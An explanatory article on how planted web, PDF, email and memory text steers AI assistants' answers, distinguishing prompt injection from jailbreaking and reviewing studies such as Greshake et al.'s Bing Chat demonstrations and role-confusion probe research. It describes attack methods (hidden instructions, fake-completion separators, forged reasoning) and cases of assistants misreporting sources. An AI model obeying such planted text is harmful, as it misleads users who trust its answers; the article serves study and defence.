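# Steering what AI systems say through planted text and crafted inputs

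## How outside text reaches an AI system's answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer many questions using text they fetch when asked, including web pages, shared documents, emails and notes from earlier conversations. Strangers write much of that text. Someone who controls a page or file can word it, or hide words in it, so that an assistant gives a false answer, leaves out an unwelcome fact or praises one product over another. The best-known method is prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows untrusted text as if it were an instruction from the developer or user. Planted text can also work by supplying false material, without any instruction.

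In December 2024 the British newspaper the Guardian tested fake reviews and hidden instructions on ChatGPT Search, the web search function of OpenAI's chatbot, which only paying customers could use at the time. *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, published by the German technology site Heise, describes the test. The newspaper made a fake product review page and asked ChatGPT about a camera reviewed there. The answers agreed with the invented reviews. In further tests, the page also contained hidden text asking ChatGPT to rate the product only positively, and ChatGPT did so even though the visible ratings were negative.

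This was a small, early test by one newspaper on one new product, and it gives no success rate. OpenAI has released several generations of models since. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, ran a comparable test in September 2026 on the AI system he keeps at home, with the opposite result. He published a fake council page about bin collections that listed a subscription price of £52, and hid instructions in it, one of which asked the assistant to tell him that the subscription was free. He asked his question by three routes, and each time the system gave the true price and reported the hidden instructions as untrusted text. This test covered only one page and one person's set-up, so it does not settle how well current assistants resist hidden instructions either.

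### What the model has in front of it

A language model is a program that continues a sequence of text. Software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. From all the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The context is all the text available to the model when it answers. The model's probabilities depend only on the context and what the model learned in training. A stranger's paragraph in the context is processed as tokens like any other text, and it can shift the probability of every token that follows.

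The context normally has a structure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that gives its source. Messages from OpenAI have the role "system", those from the maker of an application "developer", and those from the person asking "user". "Assistant" marks the model's own earlier replies, and "tool" marks the output of programs such as a web search. The application, not the model, adds these role tags. The system prompt is engineers' term for the developer's standing instructions, which come at the start of the context. The security company Tenable explains that OpenAI writes those instructions for ChatGPT.

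OpenAI attaches different levels of authority to the tags. Its own instructions outrank the developer's, and the developer's outrank the user's. Tool output, file attachments, images and quoted text have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instruction inside them as information. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks the model whether a blog comment is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and ends with a note to language models that says it is relevant and certainly not spam. The model should still answer that the comment is spam.

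Anthropic has a similar rule for its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, calls search results, documents and tool output "conversational inputs". If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take their presence into account when deciding what to do for the user.

Both documents describe intended behaviour. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that its models do not yet follow the Spec perfectly and listed reasons: training can lag behind the document, training cannot cover every situation, and a model can learn the right response for the wrong reason.

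### From the question to the page to the answer

A model's training ends before its public release, so training alone cannot supply this week's prices or the contents of a private mailbox. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents for the question, and the model answers using both those documents and what it learned in training. For a web search, the steps are roughly as follows.

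1. The application puts the user's question into the context, after the system prompt.
2. The model writes a search request addressed to the search tool.
3. The search software finds pages, and a program extracts their text.
4. The application appends that text to the context as a tool message.
5. The model runs again on the longer context and either asks for another search or writes the answer.

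*OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection*, a March 2025 advisory from Tenable, described a working way to alter ChatGPT's search answers. ChatGPT looked up keywords through Microsoft's Bing, gathered a couple of sources and wrote a summary from them. Tenable's researchers found that someone could change the answer by tailoring a website to a likely question and getting it to rank well in Bing. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when the advisory came out.

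An attacker who plants text never accesses the model or the victim's computer. But he needs the system to fetch his text for a question he can't see in advance, which is hard enough that *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) treats it as a separate research problem.

At the third step, a person and a model can end up with different versions of the same page. A browser applies the page's styling, so white text on a white background disappears. A text extractor generally ignores styling and keeps the words. Saxton had hidden his six instructions in six different ways. His extractor dropped two of them, one in a comment in the page's code and one in an image's description, so they never reached the model. The other four arrived as ordinary page text, alongside the collection days.

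PDF files have the same weakness, since the text that software extracts from a PDF need not match what appears on the page. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical in print, with five questions and an optional challenge. The text layer of one version also contained a sixth problem, an order to any AI solver to identify itself, a request for a cryptographic signature and a line from *The Shining*. He gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and asked for a worked answer sheet. Neither assistant provided a signature, repeated the film line or visibly identified itself, but both solved the sixth problem. Claude noted that the problem was missing from the printed page and said it had included the problem for completeness.

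Howard ran each assistant once on each version, and the resulting four answer sheets are too few to compute a failure rate. The assistants did not follow the hidden orders, but they accepted the hidden problem, which looked like more of the same homework. An outsider could therefore change what they took their task to be. Even this small test suggests that an assistant that is good at spotting commands may remain easy to mislead with material that does not look like a command.

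### Where an outsider can write

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of these openings. They introduced the term indirect prompt injection, which means prompt injection through a page, file or message that the system reads while serving an innocent user. Their demonstrations used Bing Chat and other applications of that year, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The list of openings has grown as assistants have gained more sources. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents (assistants that can also use tools), counts emails, group-chat messages, local files, web pages, responses from other programs, code repositories and executable files. For attacks on what an assistant tells its user, the main ones are these:

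- Web pages, including social media posts and other places where anyone can publish. The user may not even need to search. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat, running in the sidebar of the Edge browser, took in invisible text from whatever page the user had open.
- Documents and emails. Here the attacker can pick the target, because an email goes straight to the assistant that sorts or summarises the inbox. In August 2026 Techdirt reported on a plaintiff without a lawyer who had hidden prompts in US court filings. A Louisiana judge, Scott Schlegel, had warned a year earlier that a summarising tool takes in a brief's full text layer, while the judge sees only the page.
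- Images. A model that accepts pictures can pick up words inside them, and Greshake and colleagues constructed an example.
- Tool and product descriptions. An assistant chooses among its tools by their written descriptions, and a shopping assistant works from the text of listings. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a malicious tool provider can hide instructions in a description while looking just like a legitimate one.
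- Pre-filled links. A web address can carry a ready-made prompt that opens in the user's assistant. Microsoft (2026) found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons in this way, with hidden instructions added to the request for a summary.
- Stored memory. Some assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next, so a sentence that gets into the notes once can come back later. In a case that Chu sets out, a document from a routine web search corrupts an agent's memory and affects an unrelated session weeks afterwards.

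Outside text can arrive in different types of message. A fetched web page comes in as a tool message, which has no authority under OpenAI's rules. The list of available tools and their descriptions appears in a system or developer message, so a third party's wording can end up beside the operator's instructions. A pre-filled prompt arrives as though the user had typed it, as does text that a user pastes from a website without reading it closely.

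In the last case, no tag marks where the outside text begins, so OpenAI asks the model to judge this for itself and treat that text as quoted. In its example, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for an email summarising it, but the article ends with a request to search the user's mailbox for sensitive data and forward it. The model should write the summary and ask whether the user intended the other request.

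### The parties and the attacker's aims

Three parties are involved. The user asks the question. The operator runs the system, writes its system prompt and chooses which tools and sources it may use. OpenAI is the operator of ChatGPT, and a shop is the operator of its own chatbot. The attacker supplies some of the text the system reads but has no authority over the system. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack by the involvement of a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, and compares it to phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people.

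Operators also steer answers, and they do it openly. In another of OpenAI's examples, a store tells its assistant not to mention other stores and to turn the conversation to its own products. The store is entitled to set up its own assistant this way, even if the customer may dislike it. A competitor who got the same effect by planting text on a review site would be an attacker. Many attackers are ordinary businesses. Microsoft traced the prompts behind the summary buttons it studied to 31 companies in 14 industries.

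Such an attacker wants a particular answer. It may be a false statement, like the free bin subscription, or an omission, as when a manufacturer wants bad reviews left out. It may also be a promotion, which is in effect an advertisement that the user takes for the assistant's own opinion. The same methods also work for a smear, for instance by making an assistant misreport a rival's document. If a system sorts, grades or ranks things, the attacker can target that judgement, as the writer of the spam comment did.

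Greshake and colleagues grouped most of these aims under "manipulated content". In their demonstrations, Bing Chat not only repeated a planted claim but also searched for evidence to support it, misdescribed what it found and displayed sources selectively. They expected the danger to be greatest where the user cannot easily check the answer, for example with a long document or one in a foreign language. They tested a 2023 product and did not report success rates.

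Data theft and unwanted actions use the same openings as attempts to steer an answer, but they are different problems. According to OpenAI, the attacks it sees developed against ChatGPT most often try to get the assistant to send secret information from a conversation to someone else, and most of those it knows of fail. *LivePI* divides an agent's output into replies in ordinary language and calls to tools. Sending a file or transferring money takes a tool call, while misinforming the user takes only a reply. The two problems can overlap, since a reply may contain a link to a fraudulent site. Saxton relies on a program outside the model that, once the system has read a web page, blocks any action that writes, sends or runs something. It would have stopped the hidden instruction to email his files but let a false price through, because he had asked the system to state a price.

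A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training teaches it to refuse. The Guardian's hidden text was meant only to get a favorable assessment of a camera, which safety training does not teach a model to refuse. Writers disagree about how far the two kinds of attack overlap.

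## How these attacks differ from jailbreaks

### Willison's distinction

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, named prompt injection in September 2022, when he wrote about an experiment that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate text from English into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore that request and write a silly phrase. GPT-3 wrote the phrase, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) explained that this was a security problem because developers were already building software that joined their own prompt to whatever a customer typed, so a customer could override the developer's instructions.

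Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that use the command language SQL. A carelessly written program builds a database command by pasting in the name that a visitor typed, so a visitor who types some punctuation and a command can make the database delete its list of users. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as code. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had two such slots, and that attacks still worked through the data slot. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By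 April 2023 he thought separate slots would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the language model designs of the time.

In these early cases the attacker was the user. On 15 September 2022 a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to anyone who mentioned remote work. People soon got it to repeat nonsense, reveal its instructions and promise to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. Third-party attackers became part of the discussion in 2023, with Greshake and colleagues' work on indirect prompt injection.

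Meanwhile, people had started using "prompt injection" for almost any trick played on a chatbot. In March 2024, Willison (2024) published an essay titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. A short blog note, *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, reproduces its two definitions. Prompt injection is a class of attacks on applications that works by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by the application's developer. Jailbreaking is the attempt to "subvert safety filters built into the LLMs themselves" (an LLM is a large language model). On Willison's account, there is no prompt injection unless someone has joined trusted and untrusted text.

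The confusion continued after the essay. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) explained that people who had never heard of SQL injection guessed that his term, "prompt injection", meant putting a bad prompt into a chatbot. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he wrote that developers who mistake injection for jailbreaking tend to ignore it, because they don't see it as their problem if a model embarrasses its maker with a recipe for napalm. Sander Schulhoff, who runs a prompt-hacking competition, treated jailbreaking as a subset of injection until a discussion with Willison, Goodside and Greshake changed his mind, as he explained in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*.

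Taken literally, the joining test is too easy to pass. ChatGPT's context opens with instructions from OpenAI, so anything a user types there joins untrusted text to trusted text, including a plain request for a bomb recipe. Schulhoff's version, in which a jailbreak involves no developer instructions, would exclude most jailbreaks of commercial chatbots for the same reason. It helps more to ask which rule the attack breaks. An injection gives text an authority that its source does not have, while a jailbreak gets past a rule that the model learned in training and that applies whoever is asking.

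### Why a refusal rule misses planted text

Safety training mostly teaches a model to recognise dangerous content. For example, the model should refuse to explain how to make napalm because napalm is dangerous. The US government's standards agency, NIST (2025), describes further safeguards in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, including separate models that classify a user's input or the main model's output as harmful. These classifiers also depend on the text containing something recognisably harmful.

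A sentence like "This camera is the best" is harmless, and an assistant that had just read ten glowing reviews should say something like it. When the Guardian's hidden text got ChatGPT to praise a camera with poor ratings, the answer contained nothing that a refusal rule would catch. It was wrong only given what the page said and what the user had asked. A program checking for this kind of manipulation would need to know what the sources said and which words in them led to the answer.

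The table compares the typical forms of the two attacks.

| | Prompt injection through planted text | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | A third party who controls a page, file or message | The user |
| Who is harmed | Usually the user; sometimes a rival whom the answer discredits | Other people, if the user acts on the output; the model's maker, through embarrassment |
| Whose rule the attack breaks | The operator's and the user's: outside text may inform the answer but not give orders | The model maker's: never produce this content |
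| Is the output forbidden in itself? | Usually not | Yes |
| Who can notice | The user, by checking the sources; the operator, if it keeps a record of what the model read | The user, at once; the operator, from the conversation |
| Which defences apply | Training models to rank sources by authority; marking or filtering outside text; limiting what a system can do after reading it | Training models to refuse; classifying inputs and outputs; banning users |

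NIST notes that developers can adapt many defences against direct attacks for use against planted text. Banning users is an exception. NIST suggests that operators monitor how people use a system and act against those who appear malicious, but when the attack comes from a planted page, this would penalise the victim, who had only asked about a camera.

An attack can be both an injection and a jailbreak. For example, a stranger could hide a jailbreak in a web page so that a reader's assistant produces something it should refuse. This is an injection because of how the text got its authority, and a jailbreak because of what the assistant produced. The Twitter bot's threat against the president was a similar mixture, though the user supplied the text in that case.

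### Broader uses of the term

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the main security risks in software, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 list for language-model applications. SC Media, a security trade publication, summarizes jailbreaking as the form that makes a model ignore its safety protocols altogether. OWASP's list has ranked prompt injection first three years in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

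The practical argument for this usage is that the same developer has to deal with both problems, and attackers borrow phrasing from one for the other, so a checklist may not need two entries. But the usage can mislead the developer in the way Willison feared. Someone who has tested a shopping assistant with a hundred forbidden requests, and seen it refuse them all, has learned little about how it responds to a deceptive product page.

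NIST sorts attacks mainly by who sends the text. In a "direct prompting attack", the attacker is the system's main user, and a jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. NIST calls the attack direct prompt injection when the user's instructions come after more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, and NIST notes that the victim is often the user. NIST also sorts attacks by the attacker's aim. Getting a system to produce what its owner has restricted is "misuse enablement", while making it summarise a source wrongly or hide one is an "integrity violation".

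An earlier edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* classified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. The 2025 edition is closer to his view but not entirely consistent. Its glossary uses "jailbreak" only for attacks by the main user, but its chapter on indirect injection lists jailbreaking among the techniques third parties use. The 2025 edition also counts a system prompt among the restrictions an attacker may get around, whereas Willison's definition of jailbreaking covers only the safeguards built into the model.

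*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) defines prompt injection as text from a source with little authority gaining the authority of a more trusted role. A user can do this too, by imitating a system prompt or faking an earlier reply in which the model agreed to help. Ye and colleagues count such jailbreaks as injections and exclude the rest. Translating a forbidden request into a rare language, which NIST lists as a jailbreaking technique, would be excluded because it doesn't imitate a more trusted role. The paper's experiments include attacks by users, which Willison called "jailbreaks" when he wrote about the paper in June 2026. That is compatible with the paper's definition, since an attack can be both a jailbreak and an injection. This definition is more useful than OWASP's because it gives a reason for excluding some attacks.

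The definition of jailbreaking is also unclear at the edges, because it depends on people agreeing about what a model should refuse. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable. It showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert. In her account, which Willison reposted, Fable had refused to review some insecure code for security issues but complied when the testers asked it to fix the code. There was little disagreement about what Fable had done, but Moussouris thought it had worked as intended.

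### Hard cases

Suppose a customer talks a shop's chatbot into promising him a camera for one pound. This is prompt injection by Willison's 2024 definition, and the direct kind in NIST's terms, because the customer's words override the shop's instructions. It is not a jailbreak in Willison's sense, because safety training does not forbid discounts. The false promise deceives nobody, since only the customer who asked for it reads it, but the shop may lose money if it has to honour the promise.

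A real case from January 2024 is harder to classify. The delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service bot after customers found it would swear on command, according to the Economist, as quoted in *Why AI systems might never be secure* (Willison, 2025). The customers' text overrode the company's, as with the Twitter bot of 2022, which Willison called injection. Yet in 2025 he also used "jailbreaking" for attacks in which someone directly tricks a model into doing something embarrassing. Which label fits depends on whether the rule against swearing came from DPD's prompt or from the model's training, and an outsider can't tell.

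A user might ask an assistant for the strongest case against a rival's product, then publish the reply as the AI's verdict. Although the context contains both trusted and untrusted text, this is neither injection nor jailbreaking, because the user is entitled to ask for a one-sided argument and the assistant does what he asks. He deceives his readers afterwards by leaving out the question. But if another assistant later retrieves his post, it becomes planted text for that assistant's user.

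An insider can steer a chatbot's answers by changing its prompt, without planting anything. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, tighten the review of changes to them and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

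An unauthorised person shaped the answers many users got, which is what an injection aims to do. But the text was in the system prompt, which NIST defines as containing instructions from the developer or application designer. Grok followed the instruction as designed, because the system prompt has the most authority. Training a model to distrust web pages would not have helped, and the remedies xAI announced concern employees' access. If the company's management had approved the same wording, Grok would have given the same replies, but this would have been a case of an operator steering its own product.

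Some companies rewrite their web pages so that AI search tools will mention them more often, which is called generative engine optimisation (GEO). A camera maker might list accurate specifications under the questions buyers ask. If the page is truthful and contains no instructions for the assistant, this is not an attack under any of the definitions above. The answer may still favour the maker, since a truthful page can leave things out and good formatting can displace a better source. This is a question of fairness in search, similar to those ordinary search engines have faced for decades.

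The definitions differ most over false pages that contain no instructions. The Guardian's test page was one until the newspaper added hidden instructions. NIST classifies false pages as indirect prompt injection, under the term "knowledge base poisoning". Willison's 2024 wording might cover them too, since an untrusted page is combined with a trusted prompt. In August 2026, however, Willison (2026) accepted a reader's correction that an attack on a coding agent was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website.

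By that reasoning, a false review is not an injection either. The narrower usage is better here because the defences differ. A filter that removes every command from a page leaves a false price untouched. The system needs some way to judge whether the page is true, as any human reader does.

### Poisoned training data and ordinary mistakes

Planted text works while the system is answering, whereas data poisoning changes what a model learns by inserting material into its training data. NIST notes that publishers of training datasets may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content before a developer downloads it. Researchers have shown that poisoned examples can make a model summarise badly whenever a chosen phrase appears in the request. The effect stays in the model's parameters after the page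 is gone, and it reaches every application built on that model. OWASP's 2026 list also separates data and model poisoning from prompt injection, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports.

One web page can do both jobs. An assistant may retrieve it today, and a developer may collect it next year as training data.

The same list has a separate entry for misinformation, and a false answer often has no attacker behind it. A model can misread an accurate price list or invent a figure when it finds none. An instruction that the model wrongly obeys may not come from an attacker either. *Prompt injection*, a series of posts by Willison, includes an "accidental" case that began when someone used the documentation for Willison's own software to demonstrate a RAG system.

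In all of these cases, a user may see the same confidently stated wrong price. An investigator can narrow down the cause by asking the question several times with the suspect page in the context and several times without it. If the error appears only with the page, the next step is to read the text as the model received it, including anything a browser would have hidden. That text may contain an instruction, a false claim or a correct price that the model misread. If the error persists without the page, and no other source in the context explains it, the cause is probably in the model, and it is much harder to find out whether anyone put it there on purpose.

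## Why models obey instructions found in documents

### One sequence of tokens

The model receives its context as one long string, including the role tags that separate the system prompt, the user's question and the text of a web page. If a stranger types something that looks like a tag, the software typically breaks it into ordinary characters, so it does not work as a tag, as Ye and colleagues explain in a write-up of their paper for general readers. But inside the model, a genuine tag is only a few more tokens, and nothing in the model's design prevents a sentence between tool tags from affecting the output as a user's command would.

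The tags that mark who is speaking in a conversation began as a formatting trick. In 2020, GPT-3 might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", because it just continued the text. People got answers by laying out their prompts as a dialogue, with "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" before the gap for the reply. With ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI turned these labels into tags that software inserts. Developers later used the same tags to mark whose instructions a model should follow. Models follow this distinction only to the extent that they have been trained to. The same training teaches them to do what requests ask, and a request on a web page can match a user's request word for word.

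### A formal definition

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack mathematically. The model is a function f, and f(p) is its response to a prompt p. The user's target task consists of an instruction sᵗ and data xᵗ. The application joins them into one prompt, sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ, and the user receives f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ).

The attacker chooses another task, the injected task, with its own instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ. He can't change sᵗ, but he can change the data. A function 𝒜, which stands for the attacker's method, combines the three pieces he has to work with:

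x̃ = 𝒜(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

Liu and colleagues define a prompt injection attack as one that modifies the data so that the application accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task. The model f then receives the target instruction sᵗ combined with the modified data x̃, and returns f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃).

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a camera review on a page that the seller controls.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
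|---|---|---|
| sᵗ | Target instruction | The user's request for a summary |
| xᵗ | Target data | The review, which praises the pictures but complains that the battery lasts an hour |
| sᵉ | Injected instruction | An order to print a particular sentence |
| xᵉ | Injected data | The sentence, which praises the camera and leaves out the battery |
| x̃ | Compromised data | The review with the order and the sentence added |

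The simplest method adds the injected instruction sᵉ and its data xᵉ to the end of the original data xᵗ, so that x̃ = xᵗ ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ. Other methods insert something before the injected instruction, such as a line break, a statement that the earlier task no longer applies, or a fake answer that makes the first task look finished. Liu and colleagues combined these methods and tested five attacks on ten models and seven tasks. The combined attack worked best, and none of the ten defences they tested was good enough. Their models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

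In the formula, the model receives only the joined string, and joining discards the boundary between the pieces. An honest user could produce the same string by pasting in a review, asking for a summary and adding a second request underneath. The assistant should obey the second request if the user wrote it and ignore it if the seller did, but f has the same input both times and can't respond differently. Role tags make the two strings different, so the model can respond differently, but whether it does depends on what it has learned.

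Liu and colleagues define prompt injection as requiring an injected instruction, so a false review that contains no instruction doesn't count. This agrees with the narrower usage that Willison adopted in 2026. Their definition does cover small changes to an answer, because the injected task may be nearly the same as the target task, as when a seller wants a normal summary that leaves out one complaint.

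### False summaries and missing sources

In the indirect attacks that Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated earlier in 2023, a third party unknown to the user changes the data. To test Bing Chat, the researchers put instructions in the code comments of web pages stored on their own computers. They told it in one test to summarise search results wrongly, without specifying the errors, and in another to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Bing Chat denied that Einstein had won the prize, and it misreported an article that it summarised correctly when there was no planted text.

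Greshake and colleagues also told Bing Chat not to use anything from the New York Times. When they asked for American headlines, the newspaper appeared among the links but not in the summary. When they asked about the newspaper, Bing Chat replied that the New York Times had lost its credibility. In one session it cited an unrelated article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge.

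These attacks took little skill, and the researchers left spelling mistakes in their prompts to show this. The prompts often worked on the first attempt. Bing Chat's filter at the time ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it didn't block the same kind of text when it came from a web page. Greshake and colleagues compared reading a retrieved page to running a program written by a stranger.

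### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that language models cannot keep code and data apart, which is how programmers elsewhere stop text from acting like a program. The December 2025 piece is by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security.

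The standard defence against SQL injection is a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it for the visitor's text. The database interprets the command before the text goes into the blank, so it can treat the text only as something to look up or store, whatever the text contains.

SQL injection can be fixed because a database handles commands and data differently. David C argues that a language model has no such difference to enforce because it only predicts the next token. Developers can train the model to favour some text over other text, mark outside text or try to detect attacks, but he sees all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully fixed.

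David C instead suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that uses its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. An assistant with permission to send the user's email becomes a confused deputy when it sends a message because a stranger's web page told it to. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". David C advises developers to limit the damage an attack can do, or to avoid using a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

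Removing dangerous permissions helps less when the attacker only wants to change an answer, because an assistant that only answers questions may have none to remove. The attacker is exploiting the user's trust in the answer, and an operator can't remove that trust without making the assistant useless.

David C's argument shows that the design of a language model does not guarantee that it will distinguish text in a document from a user's instructions, but the argument does not show how often models will fail. Models learn many distinctions that nobody built into them, such as the difference between French and English. They might also learn to make this one so reliably that attacks rarely succeed. Finding out whether they have requires experiments.

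### Measuring which role a model assigns to text

Ye and colleagues studied how role tags affect the internal representations of several models. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, tagged as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from a token's hidden state which tags surrounded it. Because the five copies contain the same words, the probe can rely only on differences caused by the tags.

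For any token t with hidden state hₜ, the probe gives a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call one of these "Userness":

Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

"Toolness" is the corresponding probability for tool text. The researchers next took 200 real conversations and measured the users' messages twice, first inside the correct user tags and then inside tool tags. If the tags decided the matter, Userness would have fallen to about zero in the second case. It hardly fell at all in some models, as Ye and colleagues found:

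| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Removing the tags made little difference either. In a sample conversation about growing tomatoes, the user's messages averaged 74% Userness with the right tags and 75% with none. The models had evidently learned to recognise users by their writing style, which an attacker can copy. Position also matters, at least for system prompts. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the context registered almost entirely as system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens later scored only about 5% as system text.

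The messages in the table were ordinary chat, with no web page around them. Commands hidden in real pages gave a more mixed result, averaging 51% Userness and 33% Toolness across 100 attacks on an agent running on gpt-oss-20b.

To test whether these scores were related to obedience, the researchers asked an agent, again running gpt-oss-20b, to summarise Wikipedia pages. Each page hid the same command to upload a file of passwords. The researchers varied only the text around the command, using 212 versions. Some labelled the command as coming from the user, others labelled it as coming from a tool or the assistant, and some contained only filler. The researchers measured the Userness of the command's own words before the agent responded. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

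Wrappings that named the user as the source tended to score highest, so Userness might have been no more than a sign of a well-chosen wrapping. The researchers checked this with a regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01U + 0.84D₁ − 0.64D₂

Here p is the chance of success and U is the average Userness, from 0 to 1. D₁ equals 1 if the wrapping attributes the command to the user, and D₂ equals 1 if it attributes the command to a tool. With the stated source held constant, a rise of 0.1 in Userness multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8, so Userness helps predict success beyond what the stated source alone predicts.

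The paper also describes an attack that disguises outside text as the model's own reasoning. The attack worked on every model tested in 2025, but leading closed models now mostly resist it.

### Whether role confusion is the cause

Ye and colleagues say that role confusion causes prompt injection. Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, repeated part of their work on a home graphics card and found the same patterns, but he doubted that a probe reading could show what made the model obey. In an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, he compared the probe to a thermometer, which can show that someone is ill even though cooling it would not cure them.

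Mogford tried to settle the question by altering gpt-oss-20b's hidden states while leaving the text alone. Pushing them along the direction that the probe measures changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. A direction designed specifically to switch compliance on and off barely worked either, so the method was too weak to test the theory. Replacing whole stretches of hidden states cut the attack's success from 75% to 25% on 16 questions, but random changes of the same size reduced it just as much. Mogford reached no verdict, and his interventions covered only the forged-reasoning attack, not the test with the fixed command.

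One of the paper's authors replied to him that the probe measures something downstream of the cause, not the cause itself. The author based the causal claim on the fixed-command test. Success can't have raised Userness, because the researchers measured Userness first. A third factor might have raised both, but it would have to respond to real tags and to false claims about the source, and also affect obedience. The author argued that any such factor would itself be role perception.

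This reasoning holds only if the wrapping affects obedience solely by changing the command's apparent source. Some wrappings probably have other effects. One of the lowest-scoring versions presents the command as part of an earlier chat history, which also makes it look already dealt with. An agent might ignore it for that reason, whoever it seemed to come from.

Later experiments had more success in changing models from the inside. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. They trained a probe on the model's hidden state to distinguish a sentence the user wants carried out from the same sentence given as material to summarise. The probe could tell the two apart at layers well before those where changing the signal had much effect. Swapping this part of the hidden state between two prompts that called for different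 tools never changed the model's choice at layers 8 to 16, but changed it in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22.

Both prompts in that experiment were genuine user requests, so the result shows that the signal can influence which tool the model chooses, but not that the model used it to decide whom to obey. When Yu and colleagues reduced the signal in a separate test with planted commands, the attack success rate fell from 46% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks. This is better evidence that the signal affects whom the model obeys, though it comes from one small model.

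The results for a second model are less favourable to the theory. In *CounterSteer*, a Microsoft paper on a defence that edits hidden states, Russinovich (2026) shifted models along the axis between user and tool text. This changed how often attacks succeeded on gpt-oss-20b but not on Qwen3-30B, even though Ye and colleagues had found that Qwen3-30B also relies more on style than on tags. A different direction, which Russinovich derived by comparing instructions the model had followed with ones it had resisted, worked on Qwen3-30B. He calls the role signal "a model-specific correlate".

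Even on gpt-oss-20b, the planted text usually looked more like tool output than the legitimate text beside it did, but successful attacks still had higher Userness than failed ones. Role confusion is therefore a good predictor for that model and probably part of the cause, but the evidence does not show that it explains prompt injection in general. Probes also need white-box access, which outside researchers do not have for the leading closed models.

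### Planted text that gives no orders to the AI

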